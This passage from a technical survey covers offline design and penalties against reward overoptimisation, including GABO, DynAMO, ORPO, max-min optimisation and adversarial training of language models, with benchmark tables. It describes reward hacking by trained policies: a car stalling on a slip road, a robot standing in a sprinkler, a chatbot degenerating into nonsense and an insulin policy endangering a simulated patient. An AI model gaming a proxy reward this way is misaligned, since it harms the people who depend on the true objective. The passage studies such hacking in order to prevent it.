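In offline design, an optimiser searches for designs that score highly on a surrogate, the learned evaluator fitted to a fixed dataset. After the search ends, researchers score the proposed designs with an oracle, which stands in for the true objective. This is a good test of whether staying near the data helps, because the oracle doesn't influence the search and its scores show which designs the surrogate overrated.

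*Design-Bench* (2022) collects tasks of this kind so that researchers can compare methods on the same data. Simple baselines did surprisingly well there, including gradient ascent, which follows the surrogate's slope uphill. Benchmarks often withhold the best known designs. For one robot task, for example, the optimiser gets only the worst 40% of the designs, so researchers know better ones exist.

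These experiments don't test designs in a laboratory. Several of the oracles are models trained on larger datasets, and they may be wrong about unusual designs too. The optimiser also gets only one round of testing, whereas a real design team would usually learn from its first failures.

### Earlier methods

The earliest of these methods added a discriminator to a task reward. Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters. Its reward was

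λ · D(x) + (1 − λ) · O(x)

where D is the discriminator's output and O is a property scaled from 0 to 1, such as solubility. Without the discriminator, the generator raised its solubility score with single atoms and monotonous carbon chains. With λ at 0.5 the molecules were more complex, but their average score was 0.55 instead of 0.78.

The discriminator also imposed unintended limits. The molecules kept the training set's average length of about 15 characters, while the average under plain reinforcement learning ranged from 9 to 21, depending on the property. The most drug-like molecules generated were no more drug-like than the best in the training data. In ORGAN, O was a formula that software could compute. *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery* (2017) replaced it with a predicted probability that a molecule acts on a dopamine receptor, so the task reward came from a learned evaluator.

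Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, use a generative model of the data instead of a discriminator. Let p₀(x) be that model's probability for design x, and P(S|x) the surrogate's probability that x reaches a target S. They sample from a distribution proportional to p₀(x) · P(S|x). This distribution is also the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1 and log P(S|x) as the reward. Almost no design from p₀ reaches an ambitious target, so they start with an easy one and raise it in stages. At each stage they refit the generator to its own successful samples, giving less weight to those unlikely under p₀.

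Conditioning by adaptive sampling was tested on fluorescent proteins, with a model fitted to real measurements as the oracle for true fluorescence. The surrogates were trained on only 5,000 sequences from the least fluorescent fifth of the data. Three methods that ignored p₀ drifted to sequences with high predicted fluorescence but low true fluorescence. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true fluorescence of the eight methods compared, though each result is an average of only three runs.

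A generative model of the data is hard to fit when designs are complex. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, avoid the need for one by making the surrogate pessimistic. During training, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent from designs in the data, then lower the surrogate's predictions for the resulting designs and raise its predictions for the data. Conservative Q-learning has the same kind of term in its training loss.

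One task was to choose the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, given 3,200 examples. Conditioning by adaptive sampling scored 0.14, compared with 1.0 for the best example, while the pessimistic surrogate did about 1.3 times as well as the next best method. Over seven tasks, the pessimistic surrogate's normalised score averaged 0.985. Gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary surrogates came second, with 0.852.

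In *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2022) train a discriminator to distinguish the data from optimised designs using the surrogate's internal features. The surrogate learns to make the two sets of features indistinguishable while still predicting the data well. For designs far from the data, the features then lose the information that separates good from bad, and the predictions move towards the dataset's average. The best designs in the data score above that average, so the optimiser no longer favours the distant ones. Qi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several Design-Bench tasks. They also describe how to choose the method's settings without an oracle, a problem that *Design-Bench* left for future work.

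### Adaptive source critic regularisation

Yao and colleagues instead penalise the designs directly, using a source critic c. They maximise the surrogate's prediction f(z) subject to

E_data[c] − c(z) ≤ 0

so each design must look at least as typical as the average data point. For molecules and sequences, z is a point in the encoding network's continuous space, which the network can decode back into a design. For the other tasks, z is the design itself.

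If enforced exactly, this constraint can exclude the best designs in the data. In the earlier straight-line example, the data lies between x = 0 and x = 4. If the optimiser's current designs are all above 4, the best critic is c(x) = −x, which averages −2 over the data. The constraint then allows only designs with x at most 2, where true quality is 24, although the data already contains a design with a true quality of 40.

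Retraining the critic can also make the constraint swing. If every design in the next batch were at x = 2, the best critic for that batch would be |x − 2|, and the constraint would permit x = 14. Real batches are more varied, which should make these swings smaller.

In practice, Yao and colleagues minimise the Lagrangian, in which λ is the weight of the penalty:

L(z, λ) = −f(z) + λ · (E_data[c] − c(z))

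In principle, λ should maximise the minimum of L over all designs. Finding that minimum exactly is impractical, so the algorithm approximates it. It sets λ = α/(1 − α) and tries 200 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, it does the following.

1. Draw random points from a standard normal distribution, which the encoded data roughly follows.
2. Pick the point where the slope of L is closest to zero, since the slope vanishes at a minimum.
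3. Discard this α if even that slope is too steep.
4. Otherwise, calculate (1 − α) · L at the chosen point.

The α with the highest result sets the penalty for the next batch of designs. This is a rough approximation, because the slope is also zero at maxima and saddle points. The factor (1 − α) also affects which α is chosen. If the best permitted design has a positive predicted score, the factor favours a penalty at least as strong as the exact solution's.

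The method works with different optimisers. GAGA applies the penalty to gradient ascent, and GABO applies it to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the scores seen so far and proposes the designs with the highest expected improvement. GABO takes these scores from the penalised surrogate and doesn't query the oracle during the search. It proposes 32 batches of 64 designs, recalculating λ for every batch and retraining the critic every four batches. It then ranks all 2,048 designs by penalised score and sends the top one, or the top 128, to the oracle.

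### The eight tasks

| Task | Design | Size of dataset | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | Two numbers | 800 | Exact formula |
| LogP | Molecule that repels water | 79,564 | Approximate formula |
| TF-Bind-8 | DNA sequence of 8 bases | 32,898 | Exact |
| GFP | Fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids | 5,000 | Learned model |
| UTR | DNA sequence of 50 bases that affects gene expression | 140,000 | Learned model |
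| ChEMBL | Molecule with a biological effect | 441 | Learned model |
| D'Kitty | Body of a four-legged robot | 10,004 | Physics simulator |
| Warfarin | Dose of a blood thinner for a given patient | 3,736 | Linear model of the ideal dose |

Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods, with ten runs of each. With one proposal per run, GABO had the best average rank, 3.8, followed by conservative objective models with 5.5. With 128 proposals per run, of which only the best counted, GABO again ranked first, with an average of 3.0. BootGen, a method for biological sequences that ran on only five of the tasks, was second with 4.6.

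Average ranks don't show the size of the differences. With one proposal, conservative objective models had the best scores on LogP and D'Kitty, but scored −3,099 on Branin, where GABO scored −2.6. Comparing GABO with the same Bayesian optimiser without a critic shows more clearly what the critic adds. The table shows average oracle scores, with standard deviations for the single proposals.

| Task | Best in data | One proposal, no critic | One proposal, GABO | Best of 128, no critic | Best of 128, GABO |
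|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | −13.0 | −11.0 ± 7.8 | −2.6 ± 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| LogP | 11.3 | −52.5 ± 88.8 | 21.3 ± 33.2 | 135.3 | 122.1 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.586 ± 0.193 | 0.570 ± 0.131 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| GFP | 3.53 | 1.43 ± 0.00 | 3.60 ± 0.40 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| UTR | 7.12 | 5.65 ± 1.30 | 7.51 ± 0.39 | 8.26 | 8.36 |
| ChEMBL | 0.61 | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.61 ± 0.15 | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
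| Warfarin | −0.19 | 0.16 ± 1.67 | 0.60 ± 1.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The critic helped on every task except TF-Bind-8 with one proposal, but with 128 proposals it made a large difference only on GFP. Even on GFP, eight of the 16 methods reached exactly 3.74, which suggests that the learned oracle's scores have a ceiling.

### Why more checks reduce the benefit

On LogP, GABO did better than unconstrained Bayesian optimisation with one proposal, averaging 21.3 against −52.5, but worse with 128 proposals, when it scored 122.1 against 135.3.

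The likely reason is that the critic changed the ranking of the designs more than it changed the search. Across all 2,048 designs, the two methods had similar distributions of oracle scores on LogP, but GABO's own scores agreed better with the oracle's. The distance covariance between the two sets of scores, a measure of statistical dependence, was 0.54 for GABO and 0.39 for the unconstrained version.

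Good ranking is essential when the budget allows only one test, because the test is wasted if the top molecule is overrated. Ranking matters less with 128 tests, because the oracle can identify the best of the molecules tested and only one needs to be excellent. The penalty may then do slight harm by keeping some unusual but good molecules off the list.

Scoring a method by the best of its 128 designs also hides failures, because the other 127 can be terrible without lowering the score. This scoring may be reasonable for molecules in a laboratory, but a doctor can't try 128 doses of warfarin on a patient and keep the best.

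GABO's advantage did not extend far down its ranking of designs either. When Yao and colleagues tested each method's 90th-percentile design instead of its top one, GABO's average rank among the methods was 7.9, and two others tied for first with 6.0.

These results should be read with caution because the spreads are large. On LogP, GABO leads by about 2.5 standard errors with one proposal and trails by about 1.6 with 128, so the reversal is uncertain. The average score of GABO's single proposals is higher than that of the best design in the data on six of the eight tasks, but on LogP and GFP the margin is less than one standard error.

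The critic was also less reliable with gradient ascent. Adding it improved the average rank from 9.0 to 7.4 with one proposal and from 11.0 to 7.6 with 128 proposals. But on LogP, single proposals from GAGA, the version with the critic, averaged −68.6, compared with −5.4 for plain gradient ascent. On TF-Bind-8, GAGA's best of 128 proposals scored 0.722, compared with 0.977 for plain gradient ascent.

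### Molecules with rings

The LogP task shows how a surrogate can mislead an optimiser. The oracle rewards molecules that repel water, and penalises rings and structures that are hard to synthesise. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the data had a carbon ring, and 2.7% had two or more. The surrogate's typical error rose from 4.6 over the whole dataset to 16.5 for molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with at least two.

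The top molecule from unconstrained Bayesian optimisation had two rings and a poor true score. GABO's top molecule had a long hydrocarbon backbone without rings and scored 22.1, about twice the best score in the data. Yao and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's prediction for the two-ring molecule was wrong because the data lacked examples with rings.

This is also evidence against relying on a support constraint alone. Such a constraint could allow molecules with two rings, because they occur in the data, even though the surrogate's error is more than five times larger for them.

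However, a high oracle score is a questionable sign of useful chemistry. Guimaraes and colleagues based their solubility score on the same underlying property, LogP, and considered monotonous carbon chains a failure of plain reinforcement learning. GABO's long backbone counts as a success only because the benchmark uses its formula as the true objective.

### Fixed and adaptive strengths

To test whether recalculating λ helped, Yao and colleagues also ran the Bayesian optimiser with five fixed values of α. No fixed value was best on every task. Using the critic alone (α = 1) gave the highest single-proposal score on GFP, 3.74, but scored −99.5 on Branin. The adaptive version had an average rank of 1.9 among the six versions. The best fixed value, α = 0.8 (equivalent to λ = 4), was close behind at 2.4 and beat the adaptive version on TF-Bind-8 and ChEMBL.

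A suitable λ depends on the units of the scores, so putting all the surrogates' scores on a common scale might narrow the gap between the adaptive version and the best fixed value. With gradient ascent the gap was already small. The adaptive version had an average rank of 2.3 with one proposal, and the best fixed value had 2.4.

Retraining the critic mattered in the same circumstances as having a critic at all. With a critic trained only once, the average LogP score of GABO's single proposals fell from 21.3 to −55.6, but its best of 128 proposals scored slightly higher than with retraining, at 128.0. Gradient ascent did not consistently benefit from retraining. Its designs stayed clustered in one region, so the critic had little new to learn.

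### Keeping the proposals varied

A batch of near-identical designs is a poor use of 128 tests, because they may all fail for the same reason. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, point out that an optimiser which perfectly maximises any score proposes only the designs tied for the top. Their method, DynAMO, maximises

E[f(x)] − (β/τ) · KL(q‖p_τ)

where q is the distribution of proposed designs and p_τ is the dataset reweighted in proportion to exp(τ · score). Setting τ to zero weights all the data equally, and a large τ concentrates on the best designs.

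DynAMO keeps a source critic but relaxes the constraint, so that proposals must look as typical as the reweighted data on average rather than individually. It also replaces the search over 200 values of α, which has no formal guarantee, according to the 2025 paper. Instead, DynAMO derives a lower bound on the function that λ should maximise and picks the λ that maximises this bound. The bound is concave, so standard methods can find its maximum reliably, but that λ may not be the best one for the original problem.

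The researchers tested DynAMO on six tasks with six optimisers, using the same settings throughout. The table gives the results for two of the optimisers, averaged over the tasks. Both columns show the difference from the dataset. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of proposals.

| Optimiser | Objective | Best of 128 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Surrogate alone | 6.8 | −53.2 |
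| Gradient ascent | With source critic | 10.5 | −52.1 |
| Gradient ascent | DynAMO | 14.2 | 27.8 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Surrogate alone | 18.7 | 47.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | With source critic | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | DynAMO | 20.7 | 74.2 |

The critic alone made Bayesian optimisation's proposals less varied, while DynAMO made them more varied, and the best design was about as good. Gradient ascent improved in both variety and the quality of its best design. A generator that matched the data exactly would score zero for diversity, so reproducing the dataset's variety can't fully explain scores as high as 74.2.

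DynAMO was less competitive with existing methods when judged by the median score of its 128 designs. The researchers accept this because a design team usually needs only one excellent candidate. As with GABO, judging by the best design favours a method whose proposals include many failures.

### Other work in 2025 and 2026

Research on offline design has largely relied on conservative strategies that discourage overestimates far from the data, according to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026). That paper instead studies how to train the surrogate better when measurements are few. A penalty can keep the optimiser close to a few hundred measured molecules, but the surrogate may be inaccurate even there.

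*Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites an argument by Tan and colleagues that surrogates should learn to rank designs rather than predict their scores. GABO's LogP results fit this view, since most of its advantage came from putting better designs at the top of the list. Qian and colleagues include ranking-based training among recent ways to make surrogates accurate in the respects that matter for optimisation.

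*ROOT* (2025) criticises an earlier method that trains a generator on a reweighted dataset, because the dataset may contain little information about good designs far from it. *ROOT* instead learns a probabilistic "bridge" that transforms one distribution of designs into another. *ROOT*'s criticism could also apply to DynAMO's reference distribution, although DynAMO also has a surrogate that can direct the search beyond the data.

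## Experiments in simulated environments with a known true reward

Offline design ends when the optimiser has proposed its designs. In the simulations described here, a policy acts over many steps, and each action affects later situations. The theory of correlated proxies covers this case. Because the simulator also computes the true reward, researchers can test whether penalties based on the theory work.

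### Five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues used three simulations of practical problems, a chatbot, and a gridworld in which an agent moves between squares. Most of the base policies, which served as the reference, were networks trained to copy an existing controller.

| Environment | What the policy controls | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A few cars merging onto a motorway | Mainly average speed | Mainly average commuting time | Copy of a standard model of human driving |
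| Pandemic | Level of lockdown | Mainly infections | The same, plus political cost | Copy of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | Insulin for a simulated diabetic patient | Mainly the cost of insulin | Health risk | Copy of a standard insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Answers to prompts | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Language model with 1.4 billion parameters |
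| Gridworld | A robot that waters tomatoes | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, a car stopped on the slip road, as described earlier. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step saves money but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The gridworld robot can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered, and the chatbot can start producing nonsense. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, and optimising it lowered the true reward from −12.3 to −29.6.

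Only the chatbot's proxy is a learned evaluator. The others are hand-written formulas that leave out part of the objective or get it wrong, so those experiments test protection against a badly designed reward rather than against errors caused by limited training data. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, so the experiments can't show how common hacking is.

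### How ORPO works

Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. Each round of training has five steps.

1. Run the current policy and the base policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of states and actions apart. Its output, d, estimates the logarithm of how many times as often the current policy visits a state and takes an action there.
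3. Average exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's visits to estimate χ².
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (exp(d) − 1) from the proxy reward at every step.
5. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The average of exp(d) − 1 is χ², so the average deduction in step 4 is λ√χ², as the objective requires. If λ is 0.01 and χ² is 4, the deduction is 0.045 for a situation that occurs ten times as often under the policy as under the base policy. A situation that occurs half as often adds 0.0025 to the reward. ORPO subtracts λ·d instead when it penalises KL.

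Step 1 requires a base policy that developers can run, rather than a fixed dataset. The discriminator gets new reference examples in every round, so it is less likely to memorise them than if it saw the same 100 demonstrations throughout. But developers need a simulator or another safe way to run both policies.

Updating the policy before the discriminator gave slightly worse results than the reverse order in most environments, and more variable results in the pandemic simulation. Making the cap on the deduction ten times larger or smaller had little effect, but without any cap, numerical errors stopped training.

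### True rewards under each penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared divergence with KL divergence. They also compared limiting the policy's actions in each state with limiting its occupancy measure, over either states or state-action pairs. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best regularisation strength, with standard deviations. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

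| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
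| States and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The difference between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward is a rough measure of the available improvement. The next table shows how much of that improvement the best penalty of each kind achieved.

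| Penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 73% | 1% | −3% | 18% |
| Occupancy measure | 84% | 21% | 86% | 124% |

In the glucose and pandemic simulations, limiting the policy's actions prevented the worst hacking but did not clearly improve on the base policy. Limiting the occupancy measure did better in every environment, which agrees with the theory.

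The choice of divergence mattered less. Among the occupancy penalties, chi-squared did much better than KL only in the gridworld, and KL had the higher median in the pandemic simulation. It is also hard to know in advance what to count. Counting states alone worked best in the pandemic simulation, but with chi-squared in the traffic simulation it achieved only 7% of the available improvement.

In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward raised that reward from −12.26 to −2.65, but the best penalised policy reached only −10.24. The proxy contains no information about political cost and the penalty adds none, so a penalised policy can avoid that cost only by staying near a base policy that already avoids some of it.

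The gridworld's 124% shows that training on the true reward did not find the best policy there. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the gridworld policies from scratch but started those in the three practical simulations from the base policy. The penalty may therefore have helped the gridworld policy learn by steering it towards a base policy that was already good.

### Choosing the strength without the true reward

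Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not have. Their full results allow a fairer test. The strength that the theory recommends depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, and is half the proxy reward's standard deviation when that correlation is about 0.87.

At this strength, chi-squared penalties on states and actions still achieved 67% of the available improvement in the traffic simulation and 74% in the glucose simulation. They achieved none in the pandemic simulation, where a penalty on states alone would have achieved 15%. A developer who guessed the correlation reasonably well could therefore have kept most of the benefit in two of the three practical simulations.

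The most successful chi-squared penalty in each of the four environments had a lower strength, one-fifth of a standard deviation, which would be the recommended strength for a correlation of 0.98. Such a weak penalty leaves little margin for error. In traffic, the median reward (in thousands) was −1.15 at one-fifth, −1.35 at one-tenth and −54 at one-twentieth. The standard deviation of 30 at one-tenth indicates that some runs had already collapsed there, since two of the five runs can collapse without affecting the median much.

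Penalties that are too strong can also fail. With the penalty's strength set to a full standard deviation, no policy can gain more from the proxy than it loses to the penalty, so the best choice is to stay at the base policy. Yet in the glucose simulation, where training began at the base policy, the reward fell from −72.6 to −113.3 thousand. The theory can't explain this decline, so the likely cause is error in the discriminator or in the policy updates.

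### The chatbot

In the chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the density ratio from the two language models' probabilities instead of using a discriminator, and added the penalty to the training loss. Limits on actions and on the occupancy measure are equivalent here, so they compared only the two divergences.

The base model scored 16.37, and unpenalised training scored 9.16. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 ± 0.07, compared with 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL. The difference of 0.13 is about half of KL's standard deviation, so five runs are too few to show that chi-squared typically does better.

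There is better evidence that chi-squared is more reliable. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. The five chi-squared runs each won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The median KL run won 51.5%, but one KL run won only 12%, which indicates reward hacking. Chi-squared also beat the base model's score at penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two neighbouring strengths, about a factor of three apart.

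The gains are small, since the best run won only 54% of comparisons. The "true" reward is also a model's score. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on it directly because they had found that a generator could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions, an approach they call max-min optimisation.

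The worst candidate for the true reward has an exact formula. In standard units, every candidate is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst remainder gives low scores to situations that the policy visits much more often than the reference policy does, after adjusting for the part of that difference that the proxy explains. The method maximises the policy's average reward under this worst candidate, which is the sharper lower bound given in the section on theory.

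Max-min applies a much heavier penalty than ORPO when the correlation r is low. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r for max-min and √(1 − r²) for ORPO. When r is 0.9, the weights are 0.48 for max-min and 0.44 for ORPO, but when r is 0.1 they are 9.9 and 0.99.

Liu and colleagues repeated the five experiments with their own reference policies. Their table of true rewards includes a version of ORPO with more discriminator training and a linear version of max-min that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Glucose rewards are in thousands.

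| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, more discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |

ORPO did better than max-min in traffic, the gridworld and the chatbot. Max-min did slightly better in the glucose simulation and better in the pandemic simulation, where ORPO did worse than the reference policy. Training ORPO's discriminator more thoroughly raised the true reward in two environments and lowered it in two, so a more accurate density ratio does not always lead to a better policy.

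The comparison favours ORPO because Liu and colleagues selected its penalty strength using the true reward. For max-min, they selected r by the worst-case reward, which a developer can calculate without knowing the true reward. The policies selected this way beat the reference policy in all five environments, even though in traffic only two of the nine values of r they tried produced a policy that did. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to compare worst-case rewards across values of r, because each value defines a different worst case.

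Max-min had a much larger advantage under the worst-case reward, which it was trained to maximise. In units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, it scored −268 in the traffic simulation, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. In the glucose simulation, max-min scored −1.7 and ORPO scored −27.5.

However, all of these scores are negative, and the reference policy scores zero under every candidate reward. The reference policy therefore scores higher than every max-min policy on the measure that max-min training is meant to maximise. The trained policies did not maximise the bound, and the theory does not guarantee that they are better than the reference policy, although they did earn more true reward.

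Linear max-min achieved positive worst-case scores, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, when the adversary could choose only the weights of features in the proxy. The scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the features were those of the true reward, including commuting time and political cost. With the linear version, a designer can see which features the adversary weighted and check those parts of the reward. For the max-min policy in traffic, for example, the worst reward placed nearly all its weight on the distance between vehicles.

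Because the worst case may be implausible, Liu and colleagues also scored the policies on 1,000 random linear rewards at each level of correlation. In traffic and the pandemic simulation, max-min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

Their tests also cast doubt on how well ORPO's results transfer. In the gridworld, ORPO earned less than 1 at every strength between 0.021 and 0.050, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 at 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05. The reason is unclear, but differences between the two implementations may matter more than the penalty's formula.

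When true rewards are available for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for the correlation r and using its lower end. If 100 independent examples gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. Successive steps of one episode are not independent, so a real sample would need to be larger to give the same precision.

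### Natural motion and robot failures

A discriminator can also keep a search realistic when the search's evaluator is exact. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) searches for human movements that make an assistive robot fail. The robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. The simulator computes the robot's reward. Almost any robot fails if the person moves bizarrely enough, so the search has to find failures that could plausibly happen.

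The method, RIGID, trains a policy for the simulated person that maximises

−(robot's reward) − λ · (divergence from normal motion)

A discriminator estimates the divergence from 40 recordings of normal simulated motion, totalling about ten minutes. He et al. call this divergence chi-squared, but they derive it by comparing each distribution with the mixture of the two, which makes it the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It penalises rare movements much less than ORPO's chi-squared does.

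They measured the whole trade-off instead of choosing one λ. They began with values between 0.00001 and 10, then added more where the motion's naturalness changed most, because it tended to jump suddenly as λ increased. Each curve took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time. The horizontal axis is the share of motions that the discriminator classifies as normal, and the vertical axis is how badly the robot does. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the natural-adversarial frontier, and a smaller area under it indicates a more robust robot.

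| Robot's training | Area under the frontier | Success with normal motion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Several simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learned representation of varied behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retrained on failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 100% |

The standard robot almost never failed with the simulated person it had trained with, but RIGID found many failures among motions that the discriminator classified as normal 40% to 80% of the time. Retraining on such failures reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. The same search procedure was used both to find the training examples and to measure the result, so the improvement may be smaller for failures it tends to miss.

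People's behaviour in virtual reality gave some independent support. Eight novices used two of the robots normally, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make the robots fail. All the resulting points lay below the frontiers, so RIGID had found failures that were at least as natural and more severe. Another 15 novices compared motions that the discriminator rated as similarly natural, and saw little difference in how closely those motions resembled normal motion.

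The discriminator judged individual moments rather than whole movements, so it could not detect unnatural timing. It also may not have been essential. When He and colleagues repeated the search with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples without a discriminator, they got worse results in some parts of the frontier but found failures that the discriminator version had missed. They suggest that combining several measures may work better than relying on one.

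## Experiments on language models

In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the density ratio directly from two language models. When the reference is a collection of human answers, developers usually have to train a discriminator instead. Researchers first tried this with text in the late 2010s, with disappointing results. Several groups tried again between 2023 and 2026 with much larger models.

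### Why text GANs fell out of favour

Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token of human text, so their errors can compound when they generate text themselves, as in behavioural cloning. Researchers hoped GANs would avoid this problem because a GAN's generator trains on its own sentences. In 2017, Lantao Yu and colleagues introduced SeqGAN, which used the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning. The discriminator could score only complete sentences, so SeqGAN scored each partial sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores.

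The papers on SeqGAN and its successors reported better sentences than those from ordinary language models. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* that most of these comparisons ignored variety. One popular test measured how unlikely the generated sentences were under a known model, with lower scores being better, so a generator that always repeated one very likely sentence would have done extremely well. Users can also trade variety for quality in an ordinary language model by lowering its temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens. On this test, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of its successors scored 6.91, while an ordinary model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4.

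Caccia and colleagues compared models over a range of temperatures and found that ordinary language models produced better text than GANs at every level of variety, even though their own GAN had been given six times as many tuning trials. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, but its GAN traded consistency between neighbouring words for slightly better consistency across a whole text.

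In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) built both the generator and the discriminator from pretrained language models. The discriminator compared a generated text with a human one written for the same prompt. In 500 human judgements per task, raters preferred TextGAIL to ordinary fine-tuning by 60% to 35% for sentences that had to include given words, and by 61% to 23% for short stories. Without a prompt, there was no significant difference. Wu, Li and Yu suspected that the discriminator gave more useful rewards when it could compare two responses to the same prompt.

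By then, pretraining had improved ordinary language models so much that there was little reason to replace their training with an adversarial game. Adversarial training later became more practical because language models became capable enough for a copy of the generator to serve as the discriminator, and because reinforcement learning became a routine stage of their training. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator in place of the reward model in existing software, and keeps updating it. Recent methods also have a different aim. They start from a model that already writes fluently and use the discriminator to guide its further training.

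### Correct answers that resemble human ones

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward for answer y to prompt x is

V(x, y) · D(φ(y), x)

where V is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ determines what the discriminator receives, such as the final program without the reasoning that led to it. This lets a developer choose which human qualities the generator should imitate.

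The discriminator trains only on answers that passed, so with an ideal discriminator the average reward is

(pass rate) · (1/2 − Δ/4)

Here Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the features of human answers and those of the generator's passing answers. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. A generator that passes 60% of the time and matches humans perfectly earns an average reward of 0.30, while one that always passes but has a Δ of 1 earns 0.25. A generator can therefore gain by giving up some correct answers to resemble humans more closely, even though wrong answers earn nothing and Damani and colleagues describe correctness as the primary objective.

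They use D itself because the multiplying factor must be positive and bounded. Positive alternatives such as √(D/(1 − D)) have no upper limit, so a few answers with D close to 1 could dominate an update.

They tested VARL on three tasks, with generators of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Reference answers | Check during training | What the discriminator receives | Result before and after VARL |
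|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Human fixes to 22,000 programs | Program passes all its tests | Problem, faulty program and fix | Accuracy 50% to 65% |
| Stories | 25,000 human stories from Reddit | A language model prefers the story to a human one | A short description of the story | Win rate 2% to 22% |
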